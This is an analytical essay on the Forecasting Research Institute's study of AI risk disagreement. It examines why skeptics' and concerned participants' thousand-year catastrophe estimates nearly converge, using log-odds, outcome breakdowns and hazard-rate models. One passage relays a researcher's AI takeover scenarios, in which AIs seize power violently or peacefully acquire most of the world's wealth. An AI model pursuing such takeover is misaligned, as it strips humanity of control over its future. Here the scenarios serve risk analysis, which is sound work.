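# What agreement on thousand-year AI catastrophe probabilities tells us

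## The study in which the thousand-year estimates nearly met

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make forecasts and how to improve them, brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). The eleven skeptics began with a median estimate of 0.10% for the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the eleven people in the concerned group began with 25%. After eight weeks of reading and argument, the estimates were 0.12% and 20%, still more than a hundredfold apart. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, also reports the participants' answers to a broader question, which was how likely AI is to do severe harm to humanity in the next thousand years, through extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery. The concerned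 group's estimate was 40% and the skeptics' was 30%.

FRI's researchers took the second pair of figures as a sign that the groups differ largely over when AI will become dangerous. If they are right, much of the dispute about AI risk is about timing. But the two pairs of figures cover different lengths of time and different harms, and the participants gave them in different formats. Any of these differences can change a person's estimate even if their beliefs about AI stay the same.

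### Horizons, medians and ways of asking

A forecast of this kind gives the probability that an event will happen by a deadline, and the time until that deadline is the forecast's horizon. For someone answering in 2023, "by 2100" means a horizon of 77 years, and "in the next 1,000 years" means one about thirteen times as long. Both are far longer than any horizon over which anyone has checked human forecasts at scale. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that most of the evidence on forecasting skill concerns geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. One large study compared ordinary forecasters with superforecasters, people who have shown unusual accuracy on such questions, and its questions stayed open for an average of 214 days.

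A cumulative probability is the probability that an event happens at least once before the horizon ends. It cannot fall as the horizon lengthens, because anything that happens by 2100 has also happened by 3023. Someone who gives a harm a 35% chance this century must therefore give it at least 35% by 3023, while someone who gives it 1% this century can consistently choose any figure from 1% to 100%.

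FRI summarized each group by its median, which in a group of eleven is the sixth answer when the answers are sorted by size. Outliers affect the median less than the mean. The skeptics' first estimates for 2100 ranged from 0.0000001% to 3%, and the few high answers pulled the mean up to 0.54%, more than five times the median. But in so small a group, the median depends on very few people's answers.

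Elicitation is the procedure researchers use to get people to state their probabilities, including the wording of the question, the format of the answer and the order of the questions. Nobody has a settled method for very small chances. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview in which Karger, an economist and co-author of the study, says "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". Karger was speaking of an earlier FRI project, and listed what remains open: which scale to offer people, whether to give them comparison cases, and whether to prompt them to revise a first answer. The 2023 study used more than one procedure. Participants gave their probability of existential catastrophe as a single number on an online platform, where they wrote their reasons and could revise the figure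 over the weeks. Their thousand-year estimates came from a survey that divided the future into three periods and added a line for "none".

### The participants and their eight weeks

The study followed FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. In that tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither side persuaded the other. Some readers blamed this on shallow engagement with the arguments, so FRI decided to give a smaller group much more time on AI alone.

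FRI chose the skeptics from the tournament's participants. All eleven had put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had impressed the researchers or other participants with the quality of their reasoning. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned group, FRI looked for people likely to give a probability above 10%. It started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that funded the study, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field. Many of them came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources and in which worry about AI is common. Several had good public forecasting records.

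The researchers selected participants who disagreed about 2100, so the size of that gap is weak evidence of how far apart experts and forecasters are in general, and the 22 participants are not representative of either profession. But FRI did not select anyone for their view of the next thousand years, which makes the closeness of their thousand-year estimates more interesting than it would be in a group picked for agreement.

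We can't assume that either side forecasts better. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a 2025 follow-up by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), compared the tournament's superforecasters and domain experts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate overall. This comparison is more directly relevant to the skeptics than to the concerned group, whom FRI recruited separately.

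The project was an adversarial collaboration, a format in which opponents must first describe each other's position fairly and then look together for evidence that would change their minds. The skeptics began with a reading list on AI risk. Everyone argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each participant had a one-to-one call with someone from the other group. On these calls, each summarized the other's view, and then they looked for questions that might settle the disagreement. FRI staff moderated about 35 of the calls. Most of the skeptics also attended three question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

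### What they said about 2100

The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse met that definition if it began before 2100 and, for at least a million years, either world output stayed below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the population stayed below one million. One skeptic calculated that such a fall in output would imply the death of roughly 85% of the people now alive.

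| AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Concerned group | Skeptic group |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Median at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Range at the end | 2.4% to 55% | 0.0001% to 2% |

After two months of discussion, the skeptics' highest estimate was still below the concerned group's lowest.

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, one made no change and one corrected a typing error. Little of the movement toward the middle came from one side convincing the other. Around the time of the study, OpenAI released GPT-4 and public and political attention to AI surged. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates gave the policy response as their reason.

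The individual forecasts also show how much a median can depend on one person. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% because the participant in the middle made that same change, having found the reaction to AI risk more serious than expected. Another member halved an estimate of 60% without changing the median. The thousand-year medians come from the same small groups and deserve the same caution.

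### What they said about the next thousand years

The long-term survey was not part of the original design. A participant suggested it, and FRI used it to learn what the two groups expected from AI apart from existential catastrophe. It first asked for the chances of eleven mutually exclusive outcomes by 2100, several of them good or neutral. Six of the eleven make up what can be called the bad-outcome cluster:

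- humans use powerful AI to cause extinction;
- powerful AI causes extinction intentionally;
- powerful AI causes extinction without anyone intending it, through accidents or side effects;
- the population falls below half its 2023 level because of AI, without extinction;
- median human well-being falls below 4 out of 10, mainly because people use AI to do great harm;
- median human well-being falls below 4 out of 10, mainly because AI lowers it without human direction.

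"Powerful AI" meant AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The well-being score came from the World Happiness Report, which is based on people's ratings of their own lives from 0 to 10. FRI used the median country's score, which for 2020 to 2022 was Bolivia's, at about 5.7. Participants answered assuming that nothing other than AI had driven humanity extinct first.

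The survey then asked when, if ever, one of the six outcomes would occur.

| One of the six bad outcomes occurs | Concerned group (median) | Skeptic group (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The 40% and 30% come from the last row, where each is 100% minus the group's median for "none". Adding up the medians for the three periods instead gives 39% for the concerned group, close to the published 40%, and 39.6% for the skeptics, well above the published 30%. This need not be an error, because medians do not add up as individual answers do. Suppose one person puts 10% on the first of two centuries and nothing on the second, another does the reverse, and a third puts 10% on each. The median for each century is 10%, which makes 20%, yet the median of the three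 people's totals is only 10%. The remaining gap between the groups is ten percentage points by the "none" row but less than one by the sum of the periods.

The groups' estimates in the table differ considerably for each period. The concerned group's figure for the years before 2100 is more than four times the skeptics'. For the century after that, the skeptics' figure is four times the concerned group's, and for the remaining eight centuries it is twenty times as large. In percentage points, the concerned group's figure is 27.4 higher in the first period, 9 lower in the second and 19 lower in the third, so the differences nearly cancel and the totals are close. The long horizon doesn't account for all of the narrowing, since with the wider set of harms the gap was already less than fivefold for the years before 2100.

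The two sets of answers also did not fully overlap at the end. The skeptics' median of 70% for "none" was higher than the answers of about three-quarters of the concerned group. The concerned group's median of 60% fell within the middle half of the skeptics' answers, so at least about a quarter of the skeptics must have put the chance of a bad outcome at 40% or higher. Those skeptics were at least as pessimistic about the next thousand years as the typical concerned participant, although all of them had put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 2% or less.

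The survey's last question was when, if ever, AI would have displaced humans "as the primary force that determines what happens in the future" and would have at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never", and one person in each group gave no answer. Some participants added that they would not necessarily regard such a change as bad. The medians were 405 years apart even though the groups gave similar median probabilities that powerful AI would exist by 2100, 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned group. The skeptics evidently expected a long interval between AI that outperforms people at most mental work and AI that displaces humans as the primary force.

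### How the authors and others read the result

Rosenberg and colleagues treat the survey as evidence that different long-term expectations help explain the dispute. In their interpretation, both groups put substantial probability on bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, but the concerned group concentrates it before 2100 while the skeptics spread it more evenly. They also report that many participants in both groups stressed how little confidence they had in forecasts of such distant events.

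The dates of displacement fit this reading in part. Each group's median year falls in the period to which that group gave its highest figure, before 2100 for the concerned and after 2200 for the skeptics. One skeptic said that a question about the 22nd to 24th centuries would have drawn a substantially different estimate of the risk. But the skeptics' medians for the two periods before 2200 add up to 19.6%, about half of their total, and those periods end 250 years before the median skeptic expected AI to be in charge. Much of what these skeptics feared evidently did not depend on AI taking over. Of the six bad outcomes by 2100, they gave the highest figure, 4%, to people using AI to make life miserable.

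The skeptics' figures are fairly even across the three periods, but the periods differ in length. The one from 2100 to 2200 lasts 100 years, and the one from 2200 to 3023 lasts 823. Per year, the skeptics put about five times as much probability on the 22nd century as on the centuries after it.

The Forecasting Research Institute released the study on 11 March 2024. Two days later, Matthews (2024) covered it in Vox, emphasizing how little the groups had changed their views and how deeply their worldviews differed. The article described the outcomes at issue as "extinction or, at best, hell on earth". It attributed much of the dispute to different views of the long-term future but did not give the thousand-year figures.

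Those figures reached a wider audience that September through 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to work on pressing global problems. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said that both groups were worried about AI but disagreed strongly about the timing. Rodriguez, the host, called this "really, really huge" and concluded that if even skeptics expect serious danger eventually, both sides have reason to want many of the same precautions, though one side feels less urgency. That inference depends on the 30% being a considered belief about AI. If the figure mostly reflects how people answer questions about very long periods, a skeptic has much less reason to support any particular precaution.

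80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, a newsletter promoting the interview, made the thousand-year finding its idea of the week and reported that even skeptics saw a 30% chance of "catastrophic AI outcomes". It did not mention that these outcomes included a fall in well-being that most of humanity could survive. It also listed the 30% alongside the 3% and 0.38% extinction estimates from the 2022 tournament, as if they all came from one exercise. A reader could easily conclude that superforecasters in general put the risk over the next thousand years at 30%, but the figure is the median estimate of eleven people whom FRI had picked because they held a particular view of this century.

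Several things, possibly in combination, could have brought the two groups' estimates so close. Both groups may have good reasons to think AI will eventually be dangerous, but disagree about when. The wider list of harms may explain much of the closeness, since a person can think extinction nearly impossible and still expect lesser disasters. The length of the period may also have contributed, because a small yearly chance grows large over a thousand years, so people with very different views of the yearly danger can arrive at similar totals. Or the participants may not have taken in how long the period was, and answered as they would have for two or three centuries, or for a milder or graver set of harms. People with little idea of the answer may choose a middling number such as 30% or 40%, and people shown a list of future periods may give each one some probability because it is listed.

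## How much of the agreement comes from time and how much from a wider definition

The groups disagreed when the Forecasting Research Institute asked about existential catastrophe within 77 years. They nearly agreed on a question that extended the horizon to a thousand years and widened the outcome to the six harms in the bad-outcome cluster. In its summary of the study, the institute attributes the smaller disagreement to both changes.

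The published medians allow a rough split between the effects of time and the wider definition, because the survey also included a question about the cluster by 2100. That question uses the wider definition but keeps the original horizon, so its answer falls between the other two.

### Measuring the gap

Percentage points are a poor measure of differences between very small probabilities. Going from 0.1% to 1% makes an event ten times as likely but adds less than one percentage point, while going from 30% to 40% adds ten. Log-odds correct for this. They are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. On this scale, 0.1% and 1% are 2.3 units apart, while 30% and 40% are only 0.44 apart.

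Under Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies a person's odds, which is the same as adding a number to their log-odds. The distance between two people on this scale therefore also shows how strong the evidence would have to be to move one of them to the other's probability. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's odds are 1 to 4 and the skeptics' are about 1 to 832, a factor of about 208. For the thousand-year question, the factor is less than 1.6.

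The gaps in this table are calculations from the medians that Rosenberg and colleagues published.

| Question | Concerned | Skeptics | Gap in log-odds | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 5.34 | 19.9 |
| Bad-outcome cluster by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 1.88 | 27.4 |
| Bad-outcome cluster by 3023 | 40% | 30% | 0.44 | 10 |

Measured in log-odds, the gap shrinks by 4.90 in total. Widening the definition of the outcome, with the horizon still at 2100, accounts for 3.46 of that, or about 70%. Lengthening the horizon accounts for the other 30%.

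In percentage points, the result is nearly the opposite. Widening the outcome increases the gap between the groups from 20 points to 27, and all of the narrowing comes from the longer horizon. Both measures are valid. Percentage points are better for comparing the expected harm from a given disaster under each group's estimate, since a 20% chance of a disaster is worth far more effort to prevent than a 0.12% chance. To see how differently the two groups view the world, log-odds are more useful.

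Ratios, which Rosenberg and colleagues printed beside the survey medians, also have a defect: the apparent gap depends on whether the question is about the harm or about escaping it. Rosenberg and colleagues describe 60% and 70% for "none of these outcomes" as particularly close as a factor, and the ratio is indeed 0.86. But the two groups' chances of avoiding existential catastrophe by 2100, 80% and 99.88%, have a ratio of 0.80, so by that test the groups had almost agreed about 2100 as well. Log-odds give the same distance whichever way the question is put.

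The researchers used Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure disagreement in another part of the study, where they looked for near-term questions that might bring the groups together. It measures how poorly one person's probabilities would serve if the other person's were correct. The value depends on whose probabilities are taken as correct, but adding the two directions gives a symmetrical version, which equals the gap in log-odds multiplied by the gap in probability. Widening the outcome lowers this sum from 1.06 to 0.51, and lengthening the horizon then lowers it to 0.04, so each change accounts for about half of the drop.

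### The question FRI did not ask

The 70% also depends on widening the outcome before lengthening the horizon. The reverse order might give quite a different split, but calculating it would require a figure for existential catastrophe over a thousand years. The published results cover only the other three combinations of outcome and horizon.

This happens because the effect of each change depends on the forecasts it starts from. Suppose the skeptics thought extinction very unlikely this century but fairly likely by 3023. Lengthening the horizon would then close most of the gap, and widening the definition afterward could close only the little that remained.

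We can see how much this matters by guessing the missing figure. The concerned group's answer probably wouldn't be much above 20%, since their medians for bad outcomes after 2100 add up to only 4%. The table uses an assumed 22% for them and several possible values for the skeptics.

| Skeptics' assumed chance of existential catastrophe by 3023 | Share of the closing due to time | Share due to the wider outcome |
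|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 27% | 73% |
| 1% | 41% | 59% |
| 3% | 64% | 36% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% |

The first row is arguably a natural default. The skeptics put the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, about one-sixtieth of their 7.6% for the whole cluster. If that ratio held for the next thousand years, their 30% would include about 0.5% for existential catastrophe, and the order of the steps would hardly matter.

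Extinction's share of the danger may not stay the same over time, though. Several skeptics thought that killing everyone would be slow and difficult, which is a stronger objection over 77 years than over a thousand. One skeptic, called Blake in the study, asked why an essentially immortal AI would hurry, and suggested it could sterilize humanity gradually, though Blake didn't think this likely. People who reason this way could well give extinction a larger share of the danger in later centuries, and their probability of extinction by 3023 would only have to reach 3% for time to become the larger factor. So the definition accounts for 70% of the convergence along the path FRI's questions follow, but it may not account for that much in the participants' beliefs.

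### What each group was worried about

These survey medians for each of the six harms by 2100 show why the wider outcome brought the groups so much closer.

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI causes extinction intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction without anyone intending it | 3% | 0.01% |
| Population falls below half its 2023 level | 5% | 1% |
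| Very low well-being, mainly from human misuse | 2% | 4% |
| Very low well-being, mainly from AI itself | 1% | 2.5% |
| Sum of the six medians | 23.5% | 7.6% |
| Whole cluster, asked directly | 35% | 7.6% |

The three kinds of extinction add up to 15.5% for the concerned group, about two-thirds of that group's sum, and 0.06% for the skeptics, less than a hundredth of theirs. Very low well-being, for example under a global surveillance state, accounts for 6.5 of the skeptics' 7.6 points.

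Each group considers some harms in the cluster more likely than the other group does. The concerned group rates deliberate extinction by AI hundreds of times as likely as the skeptics do, but the skeptics give both kinds of misery at least twice the probability the concerned group does. Including misery therefore raises the skeptics' total more than the concerned group's, so two people can reach similar totals while fearing almost entirely different harms.

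FRI asked for this breakdown only up to 2100, so nobody knows which outcomes make up the skeptics' 30% for the full thousand years. If the breakdown resembles their answer for this century, it consists mostly of outcomes in which people live badly. In interviews and written comments, some skeptics also described humanity recovering from a major collapse of civilization caused by war, mass death or economic disaster. Such a collapse, if it killed more than half the population, would count toward the cluster but not as an existential catastrophe.

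The well-being items also set no minimum duration for the misery, whereas an unrecoverable collapse has to last a million years. One participant could therefore have counted a dreadful decade while another counted a permanent dystopia.

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked for the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32% and the skeptics' was 1%, a gap of 3.84 in log-odds. Including mass death short of extinction therefore narrows the original gap of 5.34 by 1.50. Widening the definition further to the full cluster narrows the gap by another 1.96, almost all of it because the skeptics' median rises from 1% to 7.6%, while the concerned group's rises only from 32% to 35%. The estimates come within a factor of five only when the definition includes harms that most people would survive. This supports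 the researchers' conclusion that the dispute about 2100 is about more than whether a few people would survive.

A long horizon may also widen what people count as an AI harm, because the further ahead they look, the harder it is to name a disaster in which AI would play no part. The study counted a catastrophe as caused by AI if more than 80% of a panel of researchers believed it would not have happened without AI developments after 2022. In answering the 60% question, Blake expected AI to be so integrated into society that almost any disaster of that size, short of an asteroid strike, would involve it. A war or an engineered virus could qualify.

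### How much weight the medians can bear

The skeptics' four medians for the thousand-year question add up to 109.6%, and the concerned group's add up to 99%. Medians need not add up to 100%, so the excess doesn't mean that any skeptic's answers were inconsistent.

Here is an invented group of eleven skeptics that reproduces all four published medians.

| Invented participants | Before 2100 | 2100 to 2200 | 2200 to 3023 | None |
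|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 15% | 15% | 25% | 45% |
| One person | 7.6% | 12% | 10.4% | 70% |
| One person | 1% | 1% | 20% | 78% |
| Four people | 1% | 4% | 5% | 90% |

Each person's answers add up to 100%, but the medians add up to 109.6%. The medians for the three periods sum to 39.6%, which overstates the average chance of a bad outcome in this group, 33%. More importantly, only one person out of eleven gives a figure near 30%. Five think a bad outcome is more likely than not, and four put it at 10%. If the real skeptics were split like this, "the skeptics expect a 30% chance" would describe hardly any of them. Some of the real answers may also have been inconsistent. The researchers checked the participants' conditional forecasts for coherence and dropped about 2% of them, but they describe no such check for the long-term survey.

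The same problem affects the concerned group's items for 2100, whose medians add up to 23.5%, while the direct answer was 35%. This could happen if participants feared different scenarios, because the median for each scenario would not reflect the high estimates of the people who feared it most. The skeptics' medians add up to their direct answer.

These discrepancies have a limited effect on the decomposition. If the item sums replace the direct answers for 2100, the wider outcome accounts for 82% of the closing of the gap in log-odds. If the sums of the three periods replace the published 40% and 30%, the gap disappears altogether and the wider outcome's share is about 65%. Starting from the survey's own extinction items instead of the forecasting platform's estimates gives 73%. The platform and the survey used different elicitation methods, so this last check suggests that switching between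 them doesn't produce the result.

The agreement looks weaker once the spread of answers is considered. Rosenberg and colleagues marked each median that fell within the middle half of the other group's answers. No median did for any of the three separate periods, and only one group's did for "none in the next 1,000 years". Among the substantive outcomes by 2100, both medians met the test only for powerful AI not being developed, which the concerned group put at 12% and the skeptics at 10%. The groups' agreement was therefore much firmer on whether the technology would arrive than on any harm it might do.

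With eleven people on each side, small losses of data matter too. FRI discarded one skeptic's answers on four outcomes because that person had replied before FRI corrected a mistake in the wording. Two of the four were the low well-being items, which make up most of the skeptics' total, so the medians for those items come from at most ten people. The period questions refer back to the same items, and FRI doesn't say whether the mistake affected that person's answers to them.

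In the notes to its questions about 2100, the survey assumes that nothing other than AI has caused extinction. This assumption makes little difference to most people's answers over 77 years. It could matter more over a thousand years, because someone who expects nuclear war or a pandemic to end humanity by 3023 would probably give AI a lower figure without the assumption. It is unclear whether participants also applied it to the later periods.

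Individual answers to the long-term survey would settle several of these points, including whether the skeptics cluster around 30%. The documentation for the study's public replication package, the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, describes a single data file. That file contains each participant's estimates for 2100 and their forecasts on the near-term questions, but it has no column for the long-term survey.

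### Takeovers that neither definition counts

So far the cluster has looked like the broader of the two outcomes, but it leaves out what many people who worry about AI consider the main danger. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised this in March 2024 in the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*. Greenblatt estimated that the study's definition of existential catastrophe covered only about a quarter of the catastrophe Greenblatt expected from AI takeover.

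The objection is that an AI takeover needn't shrink the economy or the population to the levels the definition requires. Greenblatt expected that, by default, a takeover would come with a rapidly expanding economy and some surviving humans. In one scenario, AIs seize power violently, kill hundreds of millions or billions of people, and leave the survivors a tiny fraction of the available resources. That fraction could still support a very large population. In another, AIs gain legal rights, compete peacefully and gradually acquire most of the world's wealth and power without killing anyone. Greenblatt counted both as existential catastrophes because humanity loses control of its long-run future, but granted that people might disagree about how bad the peaceful version is.

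Josh Rosenberg, a co-author of the study, replied that the team had first wanted a definition closer to the philosopher Toby Ord's, which includes unrecoverable dystopia and the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. After interviewing several experts, they could not find satisfactory criteria for deciding whether such things had happened. Their advisers on the concerned side thought extinction and unrecoverable collapse would cover enough of the risk. Rosenberg also pointed to the question about 60% of humanity dying, on which the groups remained far apart. Greenblatt accepted that the concerned participants seemed to disagree with the view that most takeovers would leave most people alive. The 32% probability these participants gave for mass death suggests that they expected a takeover to be lethal.

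For this sample, the narrow definition probably captured most of what the concerned group feared. The objection is stronger against the thousand-year figures. A peaceful takeover that left people reasonably content would not count toward the cluster either, and the skeptics apparently thought such a takeover quite possible. Their median date for AI displacing humans as the primary force was 2450. If the typical skeptic thought displacement more likely than not by then, but put the combined chance of the six bad outcomes by 3023 at only 30%, then at least 20 percentage points of the probability of displacement must involve none of those outcomes. This is only a rough inference, because the medians may come from different people.

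Adding takeover to the list could bring the groups closer or drive them apart, depending on how much of that displacement each side would call a loss. Answers to FRI's question can't settle this, because the question also covers futures in which people willingly defer to AI advisers that serve them well, and it is ambiguous about humans who gradually merge with AI. Rosenberg agreed that the question was highly imperfect. Greenblatt suggested asking instead whether the AIs in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. He later added the condition that people either had not intended these AIs as successors or had chosen them and would come to regret it.

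## How risk accumulates and when that makes forecasts meet

Over a long enough period, arithmetic alone can make forecasts agree. If a danger never goes away, even a small yearly chance of catastrophe eventually accumulates into near-certainty. Two people who disagree about the yearly chance will then both answer "almost certain", although they share no evidence and may fear different things.

The survey answers don't follow this pattern. If the danger had continued at each group's pre-2100 rate, both totals would have been far above the reported 40% and 30%. The answers make sense only if the participants expected the danger to fade. They could reasonably have expected this because AI may be dangerous mainly during a single transition, the danger may turn out to have been small all along, or people may learn to manage it.

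### From a yearly chance to a thousand-year total

The hazard rate, written h(t), is the chance per year that an event happens at time t, given that it has not happened yet. The survival function, S(T), is the probability that it still hasn't happened after T years. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, a paper on why things that have lasted a long time often go on lasting, uses the standard equation that connects the two:

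S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

The integral is the area under the hazard curve, which is roughly the sum of the yearly rates. The formula uses an exponential because the event can remove only part of the remaining chance of survival. If the yearly rates add up to 0.5, the chance of survival is about 61%, and if they add up to 1, it is about 37%. The cumulative probability of the event is 1 − S(T).

With a constant hazard rate h, S(T) is exp(−hT), which shrinks toward zero as T grows if h is above zero. Suppose one person thinks the rate is 1% a year and another thinks 0.5%. Over ten years, their cumulative probabilities are 9.5% and 4.9%, nearly a factor of two apart. Over a thousand years, they are 99.995% and 99.3%, although the two people still disagree just as much about the yearly rate.

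Whether this counts as agreement depends on the measure. In percentage points, the gap has almost disappeared. In log-odds, it has grown from 0.7 to 5, because the first person gives survival a chance of about 1 in 22,000 and the second about 1 in 150. With constant hazards, the gap in log-odds always widens as the horizon lengthens.

The median forecast for the bad-outcome cluster by 2100 was 35% in the concerned group and 7.6% among the skeptics, which correspond to constant rates of 0.56% and 0.10% a year. Over a thousand years, these rates would give probabilities of 99.6% and 64%. The gap between the groups would grow from 27 percentage points to 36, or from 1.9 to 5.0 in log-odds. The gap would take about 2,200 years to shrink to the ten points that the survey found, and both groups would then be at 90% or above.

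For existential catastrophe, constant rates would do even less to bring the groups' forecasts together. The medians of 20% and 0.12% by 2100 would become 94% and 1.5% over a thousand years, so steady accumulation can't explain the agreement.

### The yearly rates behind the survey answers

The survey's three periods let us estimate how each group's hazard changes over time. The concerned group's medians imply that 65 of every 100 possible futures have no bad outcome by 2100, and 62 have none by 2200. A drop from 65 to 62 over a century corresponds to a hazard of 0.047% a year. The same calculation for the other periods, using the medians Rosenberg and colleagues published, gives these rates.

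| Period | Concerned group, per year | Skeptic group, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2100 | 0.56% | 0.10% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 0.047% | 0.14% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 0.002% | 0.035% |

The concerned group's rate falls by a factor of about 12 at the end of this century and by another factor of 24 a century later. The skeptics' rate rises by about a third and then falls to a quarter of its peak. If the skeptics' rate had stayed at its 22nd-century level until 3023, their total would have been about 74%.

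These rates are approximate because the skeptics' medians for the three periods add up to more than their published total. Lowering the last period's median to match that total would cut their final rate to 0.017% a year and make the fall in their rates steeper. The calculation also treats each answer as the chance that the first bad outcome comes in that period. But misery can end and return, and a skeptic who counted it twice would have given answers that add up to more than 100%.

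Experts' forecasts of engineered pandemics show a similar decline. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, converted pandemic forecasts from the 2022 tournament into yearly rates. The experts' median forecasts for an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within five years implied a rate of 0.18% a year up to 2030, 0.35% from 2030 to 2050 and 0.05% after that. The superforecasters' rates hardly changed, at 0.04%, 0.06% and 0.05%. Clancy regarded the changes as weak evidence, partly because only 14 of the experts specialized in biosecurity.

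The experts' implied rate for non-engineered pathogens also rose and then fell, from 0.14% to 0.21% and then 0.07%. Better medicine might explain the final drop, but there is no obvious reason for a natural danger to peak between 2030 and 2050. Some of the decline may therefore come from how people answer questions about distant dates, and the same could be true of the AI survey. However, a careful forecaster might be able to defend some of the fall.

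### A danger that ends when the transition is over

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes state risks from transition risks. A state risk accumulates for as long as a condition lasts, like the risk of flooding for a town below a weak dam. A transition risk arises during a single transition and ends with it, like the risk of surgery. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, a conference talk on how technological progress affects human survival, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) treat the two separately.

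A transition risk has a ceiling. Let F(T) be the probability that the transition has come by time T, and c the probability that it goes badly if it comes. If any harm follows soon after the transition, the cumulative probability of harm is

P(T) = F(T) × c

P(T) can't exceed c, however long the horizon. Two people with the same c but different expected dates will disagree about the near future but agree about the distant future. Their agreement would then reflect the shared belief about AI that FRI's reading of the survey depends on.

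In the survey, the concerned group's median year for AI to displace humans was 2045, which is 22 years after 2023, and the skeptics' was 2450, which is 427 years after. Suppose displacement has a constant yearly chance of arriving, set for each group so that the cumulative chance reaches 50% at its median year. The chance that displacement comes by 2100 is then 1 − 2^(−77/22), or 91%, for the concerned group and 1 − 2^(−77/427), or 12%, for the skeptics. Suppose also that both groups think displacement has a 40% chance of going badly.

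| One of the six bad outcomes | Concerned, model | Concerned, survey | Skeptics, model | Skeptics, survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 36% | 35% | 5% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 3% | 5% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 0.2% | 1% | 22% | 20% |
| Total by 3023 | 40% | 40% | 32% | 30% |

The model reproduces the main pattern even though its two groups differ only in when they expect displacement. Its worst error is for the skeptics before 2200, where it gives about half the sum of their medians. This is probably because many of the harms they feared don't require displacement.

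Rosenberg and colleagues report that at least one skeptic raised their estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 from 0.4% to 1.1%, partly out of concern about a dangerous period when AIs exert increasing control but are not yet clearly superior.

The good fit is still weak evidence for the model. The model takes its 40% from the concerned group's own total, so it was bound to match that total, and there are few other figures to test it against. A constant yearly chance of displacement also makes the first years the most likely, which few participants can have believed. A group's median date is also not the same as one person's uncertainty about the date. For the three skeptics who answered "never", F(T) should probably level off well below 100%.

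Displacement may also be the wrong transition, since it need not be bad. In the model, the skeptics give a 48% chance that AI will have displaced humans by 3023 without any of the six bad outcomes.

The model fails if the dangerous event is instead the arrival of powerful AI, the obvious alternative. The two groups gave almost the same chance of powerful AI by 2100, 88% and 90%, so the timing of its arrival can't explain their very different estimates of a bad outcome by then, and c would have to be about 40% for one group and 8% for the other. For the skeptics, most of the danger would also still come after powerful AI arrived, so its arrival would begin a long state risk. The case that the groups share a view of AI but expect different dates therefore depends heavily on treating displacement as the dangerous event.

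Even with displacement as the transition, timing explains only part of the dispute about existential catastrophe by 2100. Dividing each group's probability of catastrophe by its probability of displacement by then gives the c needed to produce its forecast, which is about 22% for the concerned group (20% divided by 91%) and about 1% for the skeptics (0.12% divided by 12%). The concerned group's probability of catastrophe is 167 times the skeptics'. In the model, later dates account for a factor of about 8, and the remaining factor of 21 comes from disagreement about whether displacement would destroy humanity. The groups can therefore agree that displacement has a 40% chance of ending badly and still disagree greatly about how bad the outcome would be.

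FRI didn't ask about existential catastrophe by 3023, but the model suggests that the skeptics' probability would be about 0.8% if c stays at 1%. With an assumed 22% for the concerned group, lengthening the horizon would account for about 37% of the narrowing in log-odds if it came before widening the outcome, close to the 30% if it came after. However, this depends on c staying the same for displacements in later centuries, and skeptics who expected extinction to be slow might give c a higher value then.

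### Not knowing how dangerous AI is

The expected hazard can also fall even if the danger itself doesn't change. In 1998 the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou showed how this works for rewards that may disappear before anyone collects them. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, which summarizes the result, gives the example of an animal that stores food another animal might raid. If the animal knows the yearly chance of a raid, the probability that the food is still there declines exponentially. If it doesn't know the rate, it should average over all the possible rates.

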